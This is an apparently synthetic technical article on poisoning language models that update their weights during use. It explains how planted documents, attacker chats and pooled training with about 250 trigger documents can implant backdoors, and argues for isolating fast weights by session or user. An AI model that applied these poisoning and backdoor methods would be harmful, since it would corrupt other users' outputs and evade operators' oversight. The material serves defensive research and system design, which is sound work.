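# Isolating Test-Time Weight Updates by User and Session as a Defense Against Poisoning

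## How a deployed model can write what users say into its weights

Test-time weight updates are changes to a language model's weights that happen while people are using it. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model continues a piece of text. Developers normally set them during training and leave them alone afterwards. A model that keeps adjusting some of its weights in use can learn a user's vocabulary or the contents of a long document, but it can also learn from whatever an attacker gives it. An attack that leaves a lasting change of this kind is called poisoning. An implant is a behavior that an attacker has caused a model to learn and that outlasts the input that caused it. One defense is to confine each change to one conversation, or to a small set of weights that belongs to one user. The shared weights stay frozen, and the service returns the local part to a trusted earlier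 state on a schedule. Few researchers have tried to poison a language model built this way, so much of the evidence about the defense comes from related systems such as image classifiers and text memories.

### Frozen weights and the test-time update

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, call the usual arrangement "train then deploy". A company trains a model, copies the finished weights to its servers, and runs every user's requests through these shared weights. The conversation itself sits in the context window, the stretch of text the model can take into account at one time. If a user mentions that her sister's name is Ana, the model can use the name as long as that sentence stays in the window. The conversation does not change the weights. Gabe Goodhart, chief architect of AI open innovation at IBM, thinks people trust current systems because of this constancy: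 "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

Test-time training gives up the constancy for a small part of the model, the fast weights. As text comes in, the system takes a step of the same kind that training consists of:

W_new = W_old − (learning rate) × gradient

The gradient is computed from a loss, which measures how badly the fast weights reproduce something in the incoming text. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so subtracting it from the weights makes the loss smaller, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The text supplies its own targets, so no one has to label it. In the common form of the method, the model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a key and a value, and the step, called a write, adjusts the fast weights so that they map the key to the value. Later, the model computes a query from new text, passes it through the fast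 weights and uses the output.

Suppose a memory has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and responds to a key k with w × k. The incoming text yields the key k = 2 and the value v = 6. The current response is 2, which is 4 too low. With the loss ½(wk − v)², the gradient with respect to w is (wk − v) × k, here (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. At a learning rate of 0.25, the new weight is 1 − 0.25 × (−8) = 3. A query of 2 now returns 6, even after the original text has left the context window.

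The step closed the gap completely because the learning rate suited the key. At a rate of 0.1, the weight would have reached only 1.8 and the response 3.6, and a second pass over the same text would have raised the response to 4.56. Repetition has the same effect in real systems. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones (2026) hid short facts in long texts and had small language models with a writable memory process each text before answering. Some of the models retrieved fewer than 10% of the facts after one pass, but accuracy was in many cases above 50% after a second.

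The write also changed the toy memory's output for a key that the incoming text contained nothing about. A query of 1 returned 1 before the write and returns 3 after it. A memory with millions of weights has room to keep most associations separate, but the update rule does not guarantee that it will. A write on one subject can therefore change the model's output on another, so anyone looking for the effects of a hostile input has to check other topics too.

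### Three kinds of writable state

The fast weights need somewhere to live. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a separate component for the purpose, a small neural network that they call a long-term memory module. It sits beside an attention mechanism, the part of the model that compares tokens within a limited window. At test time the module goes on learning, while a further set of parameters, which holds knowledge of the task, stays fixed. The update has two lines:

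M_t = (1 − α_t) × M_(t−1) + S_t

S_t = η_t × S_(t−1) − θ_t × gradient

M is the memory, and S is the change that the model adds to it. The gradient measures surprise, so it is larger for unexpected text. Text that the memory already reproduces well yields a small gradient and barely changes the memory. The term with η carries part of the previous change forward, so the memory also stores what follows a surprising passage. Retrieval reads the memory without updating it, so a service could in principle allow reading or writing and block the other.

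The decay gate α sets the fraction of the old memory erased at each step, from none at 0 to all at 1. If the toy memory stands at 3, α stays at 0.1 and no new change arrives, the weight falls to 2.7 after one step and to about 1.05 after ten. Behrouz and colleagues introduced the gate to manage limited capacity. It is not a reliable security measure, because it shrinks good and bad associations by the same proportion and does not restore the memory to a known earlier state. In their experiments the model also computes α from the incoming tokens, so an attacker's text has some influence on how quickly the memory decays.

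How much such a module learns is in dispute. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the design without official code. When they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory update itself on news articles, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes and then slowly got worse. Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, had more success with a frozen model. They replaced long-range attention in the first four layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with memory modules. They first trained the added parts, about 1% of all parameters, to work with the frozen remainder. Accuracy on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, rose from 23.87% without the modules to 40.51% with them. Di Nepi and colleagues tested for general improvement on news text, while Pan and Behrouz tested recall of a document the model had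 just processed. An implant may need only that kind of recall.

In-Place TTT, the method of Feng and colleagues, updates weights the model already has, without adding any component. Most language models contain gated multilayer perceptrons, blocks built from three weight matrices. The method freezes the two that transform the block's input and makes the third, the down-projection that produces its output, writable. It processes text in chunks, which work best at 512 to 1,024 tokens. For each chunk, the model applies the current matrix and then updates it, using a target that includes information about the tokens that come next, so that the matrix stores what helps prediction. The original model needs extra training before this works. After roughly 35 billion tokens of extra training, a version of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, scored 78.7% on RULER, a test of recall from long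 texts, at a length of 64,000 tokens. The same model scored 74.3% with the same training but without the writable matrices. At 4,000 tokens, the method brought no gain.

The writable matrix here is one that an ordinary server would share among all users, so overwriting it would change it for everyone. But each update is an addition, so the current matrix always equals the original plus a running sum of changes. A server can therefore leave the original untouched and keep a separate sum for each conversation. Feng and colleagues return to the original matrix between documents to stop content from leaking from one to the next. Serving many such sums at once is a separate engineering problem, which *RW-TTT* (2026) approaches by giving each request ownership of its state.

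The third option is a low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA after the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA* for fine-tuning with fewer trained parameters. The original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen, and the product of two thin matrices, B and A, is added as a correction, so for an input x the layer computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so a new adapter changes nothing until it is trained. The two thin matrices hold far fewer numbers than W₀. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a correction of rank 4 needs 98,304. For the whole of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and they calculated that a hundred adapted models would take up 354 gigabytes in total instead of 35 terabytes. Files this small make it practical for a service to keep a separate adapter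 for every user.

Hu and colleagues trained their adapters on prepared examples before deployment. An adapter becomes a set of fast weights when a service applies the update rule to A and B during use. They also describe adding BA into W₀ so that the adapted model runs at full speed. A service that wants to keep users' updates separate has to be careful with this step, because BA then becomes part of the matrix that all requests on that machine use.

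### Memory that people can read

Most of what users know as an assistant's memory is text stored outside the model's weights. The software saves a sentence such as "prefers code examples over prose explanations" (an example from *MAPLE*, 2026) in a database and pastes it into the context window of a later conversation. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes text memory, which consists of separate units that one can open and change individually, from memory in weights, which takes effect implicitly whenever the model runs.

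A defender who suspects poisoning can search a text memory for the offending entry and delete it, but weights have no separate entries. The weight 3 in the toy memory could have come from the key 2 with the value 6 or from the key 1 with the value 3, and the weight alone doesn't show which. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) stores its conversational memory as text partly because parameter updates are hard to revise and can damage what the model already knows. However, storing information in weights adds capacity without lengthening the prompt, and lets the model learn habits that no one has to spell out as instructions.

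Products have so far kept what they remember about users in readable form, outside the weights. In early 2026 the AI news site Transformer reported, in *Teaching AI to learn*, that developers freeze the weights of frontier models at deployment and that the memory of Anthropic's assistant Claude is a separate database. LoRA is commercially available, for instance on Google's Vertex AI platform, where customers can use it to tune Gemini models, but they have to start a training job, and ordinary chats don't change the weights. Titans and In-Place TTT remain research prototypes. Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans models of 170 to 760 million parameters, and Feng and colleagues retrofitted In-Place TTT to models of up to 14 billion. Work on both continues with *Titan-Llama* and *Select-TTT*, both from October 2026, the second of which builds on the In-Place design. Researchers can therefore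 address the security questions before wide deployment, when doing so is easier.

### How poison gets in

The simplest route is for an attacker to use their own account to chat with a model that learns from chats, since they can then choose what it learns from. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models and found that learning from an attacker's messages within a session raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests by 13 percentage points on average, compared with the same messages without learning. The service in their setup discards the adapter when the session ends, so the damage is limited to the attacker's own session. If other users' requests ran through the same adapter, the damage would affect them too.

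An attacker can also plant content in a web page, shared file or email that another user's session will process. The victim's own assistant then writes that content into the victim's state, with the victim's permissions. The best evidence for this route concerns agents with text memories. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) measured whether planted instructions still took effect in a later session, and in several settings the success rate remained high after five harmless interactions in between. Those rates are not estimates for fast weights, which store and lose information differently. But the content enters the same way, and isolating users from one another does not block it, because nothing has to pass from one user's state to another's.

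The last route requires pooling, in which a service trains shared weights on data from many users, as the code editor Cursor does when it retrains on its users' interactions. The attacker contributes poisoned examples and waits for the next round of training. Even a large number of honest users may not dilute these examples enough to make them harmless. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with the size of the model or its training data, and that 250 were enough in experiments on pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. Whether the number stays as flat when a model learns from conversations is an open question. Still, a defense that relies on attackers being a tiny fraction of all users assumes that dilution works, and that assumption failed in the pretraining experiments.

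### The scope of a write

The harm any of these routes can do depends on who else's requests run through the changed weights. The scope of a write is the set of sessions whose outputs it can affect, meaning every session that could come out differently if the whole service were run once with the write and once without it. There are four sizes of scope to choose from.

1. One session: the write can affect the rest of the conversation in which it happened, and the service discards it at the end.
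2. One user: the write carries over into that person's later sessions, typically through a private adapter, which the service trains on one user's input and applies to that user's requests only.
3. One group: everyone in a defined circle, such as the employees of one company, uses the same writable weights.
4. Everyone: the write changes weights that all users' requests pass through.

The learning method does not determine an update's scope. The same update to the same down-projection matrix has session scope if the server keeps it with one conversation, and reaches everyone if the server saves it over the original matrix. In the toy memory, an attacker who writes the value 6 under the key 2 gets 6 back in either case. A stranger whose text produces the query 2 also gets 6 only if the update reaches everyone. The implant has then passed from one user's session into another user's outputs,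 which is cross-user spread.

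## Deciding how far one user's write may reach

The best-measured cases of cross-user spread come from image classifiers. A classifier trained on clear photographs makes many more mistakes in fog or snow, and test-time adaptation lets it adjust to such conditions as pictures arrive. Many versions of the method adjust to a whole batch of pictures at once, or keep one running set of weights for everyone who sends pictures, so strangers' inputs help determine the answer a user gets. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used networks far smaller than today's language models, so they are better evidence of how spread happens than of how often it would happen in an assistant.

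### Sharing a batch with an attacker

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, let an attacker insert a few malicious pictures into a batch of 200. In each trial they picked another user's picture and a wrong label at random, and the attacker designed the malicious pictures to make the classifier give the victim's picture that label, without altering the victim's picture itself. On ImageNet-C, a standard test set of photographs with added corruptions such as noise and fog, ten malicious pictures (5% of the batch) succeeded in 92.80% to 99.47% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods the classifier used. The attack was weaker on CIFAR-10-C, a set of much smaller pictures, where 5% of the batch succeeded about a quarter of the time and the attacker needed 20% to succeed more than 80% of the time.

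The attack worked through batch normalization, a step inside the network that rescales each internal value z with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the whole batch:

z_out = (z − μ) / σ

If the victim's picture produces a value of 4 in a batch with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the next layer receives 2. If malicious pictures raise the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 3, the next layer receives about −0.33. The classifier recomputes both statistics for the next batch, so this attack does not need an implant. One user's input can change another's output even when every weight stays the same, as long as some step in the computation mixes their data. Language models usually normalize each token's values separately and so lack this channel, but a reviewer should look for others like it.

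Overall accuracy is not a reliable sign of such an attack. In one experiment on CIFAR-10-C, Wu and colleagues designed the malicious pictures to leave everyone else's results unchanged as far as possible. When these pictures made up 20% of the batch, the attack still succeeded in more than 75% of trials, while accuracy on the other pictures fell by only about 2%. But the attacker had access to the current weights and the other users' pictures, which a malicious insider might have but an ordinary customer would not.

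### Attackers who see less

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who could send pictures to a classifier shared by many users but could not see its weights or answers. The attacker knew which adaptation method the classifier used and had some pictures that resembled its training data. The classifier kept its changes from one input to the next, so the poison could affect later users.

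In one case, poisoning the adaptation method DUA with ten pictures that had random noise added cut accuracy on undamaged test pictures from 76.20% to 41.83%, although DUA updates less than 1% of the model's parameters. A small writable part can evidently do a lot of damage if everyone's requests pass through it. Compressing the pictures, resizing them at random or reducing their color depth did not stop the attacks Cong and colleagues tested these defenses against. Training the classifier on poisoned examples beforehand did stop them, but it lowered accuracy and made each pass over the training data take about 13 times as long.

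Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that earlier work had overstated the danger by assuming the attacker had too much access. Their attacker starts with the original weights, which are often public, and sees only the answers to its own queries. It uses those answers to train a copy of the live model. But the setup favors the attacker in another way, because it supplies half of all the pictures, far more than one account could contribute to a large service.

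Under these rules, the outcome depended heavily on the adaptation method. With TENT, a simple method that pushes the classifier toward more confident answers, the error on honest users' pictures from CIFAR-10-C rose from 19.72% to 73.86%. Honest users would have been better off without adaptation, since the same classifier with frozen weights had an error of 43.81%. With CoTTA and ROID, two methods that keep pulling the model back toward its original weights, the error started at about 16% and stayed below 21% under every attack. Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted to the weaker access, raised TENT's error only to 26.04%, and Cong and colleagues' attack raised it to 33.78%.

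Simple precautions explain part of the difference. Su and colleagues added a filter to plain TENT-style adaptation that ignores pictures the classifier is unsure about. Under the strongest attack, the filter cut the error from 73.86% to 35.86%, and adding a check against altered copies of each picture cut it to 20.05%. Against an attack that makes the classifier confidently wrong, the filter alone cut the error only from 54.07% to 46.24%. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, found the same weakness with an attacker who had full access. In their test, 20% of the pictures in each batch were malicious before filtering for confidence, and at least 15% of the remaining pictures were malicious afterward.

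These results are more encouraging for shared adaptation than those of the 2023 experiments. But Su and colleagues measured the average error across honest users' pictures, and CoTTA or ROID could keep that average low and still fail against an attack on one chosen picture. Error on pictures, whether average or on one target, also has little to do with hidden behaviors in a language model.

### Whether a larger pool dilutes the poison

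A short proof by Park and colleagues shows that a large user base does not by itself make poison harmless, even though one attacker among a million users supplies only a millionth of the data. If an attacker shifts m out of n values by an amount L, the mean moves by m × L / n. A larger n reduces this shift, but the attacker can compensate with a larger L. For example, the honest values 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a mean of 2.5, and adding a single malicious value of 1,000 raises it to 202. The median of the same five values is 3. As long as attackers supply fewer than half of the values, the median stays between the smallest and the largest honest one.

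Park and colleagues therefore replaced the mean with the median in batch normalization, and they report better robustness with all seven adaptation methods they tried. They still used an average to compute the spread of the values, because using a median there reduced accuracy too much.

Pooling contributions can dilute poison only if each one is limited in size. A service that trains on conversations could, for instance, cap the gradient from any one conversation. Whether the poisoned behavior persists under such a limit depends on whether training on honest users' data counteracts it.

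In tests on image classifiers, clean pictures repaired the damage from earlier poisoned ones but gave little protection against later ones. Cong and colleagues sent 500 poisoned pictures and then 500 clean ones through a DUA classifier, and its accuracy on blurred pictures ended at 66.17%. In the opposite order, it ended at 44.43%. With a different adaptation method, 5,000 clean pictures raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, and 100 poisoned ones then lowered it by 22.6 points.

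Honest data help less against a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 documents were enough to plant such a backdoor. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents paired a trigger with gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared. The attack failed with only 100 such documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

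The same researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a base model into an assistant. Of their experiments, this is the closest to a service training an update on many users' conversations. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. A given number of poisoned examples worked about equally well whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. The researchers got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

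A plausible explanation is that honest users almost never type the trigger, so their data do not correct the model's response to it. In the classifiers, by contrast, every clean picture passed through the averages that the attacker had disturbed, which helped restore them.

These experiments tested only a few simple backdoors. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later safety training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The experiments therefore don't establish 250 examples as the threshold for an assistant, or show that a more complicated behavior would take as few. The finding that adding clean data is a poor way to keep a backdoor out probably does carry over.

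If the number of examples an attacker needs stays roughly constant as a service grows, the service becomes easier to poison. Suppose one account in 10,000 is hostile, and each hostile account contributes three poisoned conversations to a round of training. A service with 100,000 users collects 30, and a service with a million users collects 300. The share of poisoned conversations is the same in both, but an attack that needs 250 examples would work only in the larger one.

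### Why separate state stops the spread

Keeping users' state separate works however many attackers there are. The goal is noninterference, a term from computer security that here means one user's inputs cannot change another user's outputs through the model's state. For an isolated design, the proof takes only a few lines.

Let W be the shared weights and s_B the private state of a user called B, meaning B's fast weights or private adapter. When B sends an input x, the service computes

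output = f(W, s_B, x)

new s_B = g(W, s_B, x)

where f stands for running the model and g for the write. Suppose that the service never changes W, and that it changes s_B only when B sends something. Now compare two runs of the service in which B sends the same inputs, while another user, A, sends harmless messages in one run and an attack in the other.

Before B's first request, s_B has the same starting value in both runs. B's input is also the same, so f returns the same output and g returns the same new state. Anything A sends in the meantime changes only s_A, so B's second request uses the same W and s_B in both runs and again produces the same output and new state. The same reasoning applies to every later request, so B's outputs are identical whatever A wrote. If the outputs are partly random, their probabilities are identical for the same reason.

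The proof also covers session scope if "session" replaces "user". If "group" replaces it, the proof shows that an implant cannot leave the group, though it can still reach every member. The argument does not depend on how clever A's attack is, how fast the model learns or whether a filter recognizes the poison, so it gives a much stronger guarantee than any of the defenses in the classifier experiments. Wu and colleagues made the same point about classifiers in a footnote, where they noted that methods that adapt to one picture at a time avoid the risk described in their paper but usually perform worse than methods that learn from a batch.

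The proof is only as good as its assumptions, and a real service can break all of them.

- W stays fixed. The operator breaks this assumption by merging one user's adapter into the shared matrices, or by retraining W later on what users wrote.
- Only B's requests change s_B. A bug that saves A's update under B's name breaks it, and so does a server that fails to clear a slot in memory before giving it to B.
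- The functions f and g read nothing except W, s_B and x. Batch normalization breaks this, as does a cache or document store that several users can write to.
- B sends the same inputs in both runs. That is no longer true if A plants a document that B's assistant reads, and one such document can reach many isolated users.

Engineers can look for merged adapters, misfiled state and shared caches and fix what they find, but they have much less control over what B reads.

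### How many sessions one write can reach

A hypothetical service illustrates how much scope matters. It has 1,000,000 users, each of whom starts 10 sessions a month, spread evenly over 30 days. One attacker makes one successful write, and a session counts as exposed if it uses the changed weights.

| Scope of the write | Sessions exposed |
|---|---|
| One session | 1 |
| One user | about 10 a month |
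| A team of 200 | 2,000 a month |
| Everyone | 10 million a month |
| Everyone, with a rollback after five hours | about 69,000 in total |

The last figure comes from dividing 10 million sessions by 720 hours, which gives about 13,900 sessions per hour, or about 69,000 in five hours. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real product.

Who is exposed matters as much as how many. If the attacker writes through their own account, session or user scope exposes only the attacker. Team scope also exposes colleagues, who account for 1,990 of the team's 2,000 monthly sessions. An attacker would need a million successful writes to reach all million users of an isolated service, but only one if the service shares writable weights. However, a planted document can produce many of those million writes with little effort.

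The implant may do no harm in most of the sessions exposed to it. If it is a backdoor whose trigger appears in one session out of 1,000, it activates about 10,000 times a month when the write is global and twice when the write is limited to the team. Rolling back the global write after five hours would limit it to about 69 activations. The ratios between the scopes stay the same however rare the trigger is.

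Fast rollback is a poor substitute for a narrow scope. The global write exposes about 35 times as many sessions in five hours as the team's write does in a month. The operator would have to undo the global write within nine minutes to match the team's monthly figure, and within three seconds to match a single user's. The operator must also notice the problem first, and an implant that barely changes average performance can go unnoticed for much longer than that.

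The sensible default is therefore the narrowest scope in which the learning is still useful. What a model learns from a long contract is mostly useful in the session about that contract, so the service can discard it afterwards. A person's preferred writing style is useful in all of their sessions, which justifies user scope, although a bad write then also lasts until the next reset. A team should share writable weights only if its members need to learn from each other's sessions, since one careless or compromised account can then expose all of them. No live conversation needs to change the weights for everyone. An operator who wants all users to benefit from something the model has learned can test the change first and release it as a new version, as developers already do with frozen models.

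## Keeping fast weights inside one session

With session scope, the noninterference proof holds only if the server keeps each conversation's state separate at every token. This is difficult in practice because servers get much of their speed from processing many people's requests together.

### Why batching endangers private state

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the graphics processor (GPU) has to read the model's weights from memory. For a single request, the reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore combine requests into a batch, read each weight once and apply it to all of them. This works because all the requests need the same weights. If every session has its own version of a matrix, the server can no longer use one multiplication for the whole batch.

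A server that batches such sessions carelessly can corrupt them even without an attacker. Suppose sessions A and B both start with the toy memory's weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.25. A stores the value 6 under the key 2, which should give A a weight of 3. B stores the value 4 under the same key, which should give B a weight of 2. If the server makes both writes in one slot, A's first, the weight ends at 2, and A's query of 2 returns B's value, 4. If the server averages the two gradients, as ordinary training does, the weight becomes 2.5 and both sessions get 5, which neither stored.

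Systems that serve many users' adapters already batch requests with different private weights, but those weights stay fixed while the model generates text. Fast weights change during generation, at different times in different sessions. The simplest safe solutions, processing one session at a time or running a separate copy of the model for each session, both waste most of the GPU's capacity.

### Owners, versions and commits

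*RW-TTT* describes a server that batches these sessions without mixing them. Each set of fast weights belongs to exactly one request and has a version number. The server treats each step of generation as either a READ or a WRITE. A READ uses the fast weights to compute the next token and adds to a buffer for the next update, but leaves the version number unchanged. When the buffer holds a full chunk, a WRITE uses it to compute new fast weights.

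One round of the server's loop goes as follows.

1. The scheduler looks at the next step of every active request and groups READs with READs and WRITEs with WRITEs, provided their fast weights have the same type and shape.
2. It checks that each request is about to use the latest committed version of its own state, and that no two requests in the group would write to the same slot. Different requests can be at different version numbers.
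3. The GPU runs the group. A table called the owner map records which row of the batch belongs to which request, and the server uses it to return each output.
4. After a WRITE, the server has a candidate for each owner's next version. No READ can use the candidate until the server commits it, which means storing it in the owner's slot and raising the version number by one.

If a write fails, the server discards the candidate and keeps the old version. It does the same when speculative execution, in which the server works ahead on a guess about the coming tokens, turns out to have guessed wrong. Suppose session A is at version 4 with a weight of 3, and a write based on guessed text produces a weight of 2. If the guess is wrong, the server rolls back to version 4 and the weight of 3. Without the rollback, the session would have learned from text that never appeared in it.

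The scheduler can also delay a step briefly to fill a group, but this raised throughput only slightly in a simulation. Allowing a wait of up to four steps increased it from 272.57 to 276.44 tokens per second, while the 95th-percentile time to first token rose from 50 to 108 milliseconds. Waiting also makes one user's response time depend on other users' traffic. Noninterference does not rule this out because it covers only the content of the model's outputs, not their timing.

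These rules cover state with a single owner. Weights that several requests update at once need further coordination, so the design suits weights scoped to one session better than weights shared by a team.

### What the tests measured

A version of Qwen3-4B converted to In-Place TTT ran on one GPU. Eight sessions each had a 4,096-token prompt and generated 512 more tokens, with a write to the fast weights after every 128 tokens.

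| Method | Tokens per second, all sessions together | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 29.51 | – |
| Three separate copies of the model | 79.78 | 32.50 |
| Grouping compatible steps only | 226.24 | 33.39 |
| Full system | 274.61 | 33.53 |
| Full system, writes in bursts | 177.55 | 33.38 |
| Full system, all-update stress test | 174.66 | 33.42 |

With the full system, each session received about 34 tokens per second, compared with fewer than 4 when the sessions took turns. Most of the gain came from grouping. Adding the commit step, which is part of the isolation, left throughput practically unchanged at 226.25 tokens per second. However, only 32 of the main test's 4,096 steps were writes, which made it a favorable test. In the two tests with heavier writing, throughput fell by about 35% but was still around six times that of serving one session at a time.

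The batched model also behaved almost exactly like the original. On RULER, the test of recall from long texts, it scored 76.41 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 76.30 for the original, and both scored 67.72 at 64,000. Average scores can hide an occasional mix-up between sessions, so the researchers injected five kinds of failure involving owners and versions. The system passed all five checks.

These tests measure speed and correctness, not security. They didn't include an attacker who, for example, cancels requests mid-write or looks for an input that causes errors in the owner map. The system also doesn't check the content of updates before committing them, so it stores a poisoned update in its owner's slot as reliably as a harmless one.

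It is also unclear how far the results carry over to a large service. The timings exclude prompt processing. The evidence on irregular traffic comes from a simulation, in which throughput stayed between 79.4% and 97.0% of its level under even traffic. The researchers ran eight complete copies of the model on eight GPUs, but did not test a model split across several GPUs, as the largest models are. They checked that the ownership rules work for low-rank adapters that change during use, but did not measure the adapters' performance.

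### How much memory a session needs

The price of private fast weights is mostly memory, and the model's dimensions give a minimum. According to the configuration file that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, publishes for Qwen3-4B, the model has 36 layers, and each down-projection matrix measures 2,560 by 9,728. Feng and colleagues made this matrix writable in every sixth layer, so in six layers altogether. At two bytes per weight, one session's fast weights take up

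6 × 2,560 × 9,728 × 2 bytes ≈ 299 megabytes

Servers already keep another kind of private state for each conversation, the key-value cache. It holds the keys and values that the attention layers have computed for earlier tokens, so that the model does not have to compute them again. Qwen3-4B stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for 8 attention heads in each of the 36 layers. For each token, that makes

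2 × 128 × 8 × 36 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes

One session's fast weights therefore take as much memory as the cache for about 2,027 tokens. They would be about ten times as large as the cache for a 200-token conversation and about 3% as large as the cache for a 64,000-token one. A short conversation may not need its own copy, because a session can read the shared original matrices until its first write.

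The fast weights of 27 sessions take up about as much memory as the whole model. A server that keeps a backup for rollback needs a second copy of a session's fast weights while the backup exists. Actual memory use can also be much higher than the combined size of the model, caches and fast weights. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, the *RW-TTT* prototype used 65.58 GiB for seven sessions, more than twice that combined size, and an eighth session exceeded the GPU's memory. An operator should therefore limit how many sessions one account can keep open, because a single user could otherwise fill the memory even without a poisoning attack.

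Fast weights take up more memory relative to the cache in newer models with smaller caches. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-4B as using full attention in only 8 of 32 layers, which cuts the cache that grows with the text to 32,768 bytes per token. If an operator made five of its down-projections writable, they would take up 236 megabytes, as much as the cache for 7,200 tokens. *Select-TTT* also uses the down-projection as its fast weights, so the same arithmetic applies to it.

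Making fewer layers writable saves memory, but the model learns less from long texts. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, varied the number of writable layers in a model with 24 layers and 760 million parameters. With one or three writable layers, the model did not keep up with full attention as texts got longer. With six it did, and twelve improved little on that. They chose six, which made 88 million parameters writable, more than a tenth of the model.

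A small separate memory takes less storage. The parts that Pan and Behrouz added to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct contain 17.23 million parameters, or about 34 megabytes at two bytes each, and not all of these need to change during use. Because the added memory replaces part of the key-value cache, the model used 24% less memory than the original while generating text. Its peak memory use while processing a prompt was higher than the original's unless every layer was converted.

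### Where a session ends

A session boundary is a point after which no output depends on earlier input, except through text that the user or the service deliberately carries over. Restoring the original fast weights is necessary but not sufficient, because the server also holds other data computed from the earlier input.

One example is the buffer of tokens waiting for the next write. Tandon and colleagues update the weights once every thousand or so tokens, so the buffer can hold almost a thousand when a conversation ends. If the server restores the weights but doesn't clear the buffer, the next session's first write will include the previous user's text. In designs like Titans, the server also has to clear the running change S, which would otherwise carry part of the old updates into the new memory.

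The key-value cache has to be cleared too. In Pan and Behrouz's main setup, the layers without a memory module could still use ordinary attention to access earlier tokens. When the researchers restricted those layers to short windows, accuracy on QuALITY fell from 40.51% to 35.2%, and on RULER the model could no longer reliably retrieve facts from earlier parts of the text. Much of what it had recalled must have come through the cache, so earlier text could still influence the model if only the memory modules were cleared.

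The end of a document is usually an obvious place for researchers to reset fast weights, but even that reset can be inconvenient. Tandon and colleagues left documents shorter than 8,000 tokens out of their first training phase because resetting between documents slowed their system.

Chats have no such natural ending, since people leave them open for weeks and change the subject. A service can end a session when the user starts a new chat, after a period without activity, or when the conversation reaches a maximum length. A maximum length also limits how far the weights can move if the size of each update is capped, because the total change after n updates is at most n times the cap. Feng and colleagues used such a cap to keep the model stable when evaluating Qwen3-4B. However, a small change may still be enough for an implant.

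The provider also has to decide whether a session belongs to an account or to an individual customer. Suppose a company builds a help desk on a language model and sends all its customers' questions through one account. If the provider treats everything from that account as one session, all those customers share the same fast weights. The provider should require a separate session for each customer's conversation, and issue the session identifiers itself so that one customer cannot guess another's.

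An automated agent may need boundaries within a single task. If it reads 40 web pages in one session, a malicious first page can affect how it reads the other 39. Restoring the weights after each page and carrying over only written notes would prevent that influence from passing through the weights, but the notes could still contain the attacker's instructions.

### Resuming, branching and delegating

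Users expect to reopen old conversations. The service can save each conversation's fast weights, which at 299 megabytes each would take up about 15 gigabytes for a user with 50 conversations. Or it can save only the text and process it again, which takes far less storage but more computation. An implant returns either way, because the saved weights still contain it and reprocessing the poisoned text produces the same kind of write. Deleting the fast weights therefore doesn't cure poisoning if the service keeps the full transcript.

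Saved fast weights are also specific to the release of the shared model that produced them. With In-Place TTT, adding an old session's accumulated changes to a new model's matrix produces an untested combination. When the shared model is updated, the service should process the session's text again or start fresh.

A user who notices something suspicious in a pasted document may branch the conversation by editing the message before it. An ordinary server then drops the later part of the key-value cache, which removes the document. With fast weights, what the model learned from the document stays in the matrix unless the server also restores a version from before the document. Because writes happen only at the end of a chunk, the server has to restore the last version saved before the edited message and reprocess the text from there up to the edit. *RW-TTT* supports branches with an operation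 called fork, which gives the new branch its own owner and its own sequence of versions, so later writes in one branch do not reach the other. Both branches still keep everything learned before the fork.

The same choice comes up when an agent starts subagents, helper processes that each handle part of a task. If they inherit the agent's fast weights, any implant in those weights is copied into every subagent. The safer default is to start each subagent with the original weights and a written task, and to discard its fast weights when it reports back. The agent then receives only text. It will still learn from that text, so a subagent that has read a malicious page can pass on some of the damage, but a short report gives the attacker less text to work with than the full page. The operator should never add a subagent's weight changes to the agent's own, even though In-Place TTT's sums make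 this easy, because that would bring in everything the subagent had learned.

### Reusing cached text

Many requests to a service begin with the same text, such as the operator's standing instructions. Servers save work by computing the key-value cache for this prefix once and reusing it for everyone. With frozen weights, this does not let one user influence another, because the cached values depend only on the prefix.

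With fast weights, the cached values can also depend on what a session has learned, because the layers above a writable matrix compute their keys and values from its output. Suppose user A's session learns from a malicious document and then processes a popular article. If the server caches the article and looks it up by text alone, user B, who opens the same article, gets values computed with A's weights. The malicious document can then influence B's output even though it never altered B's fast weights.

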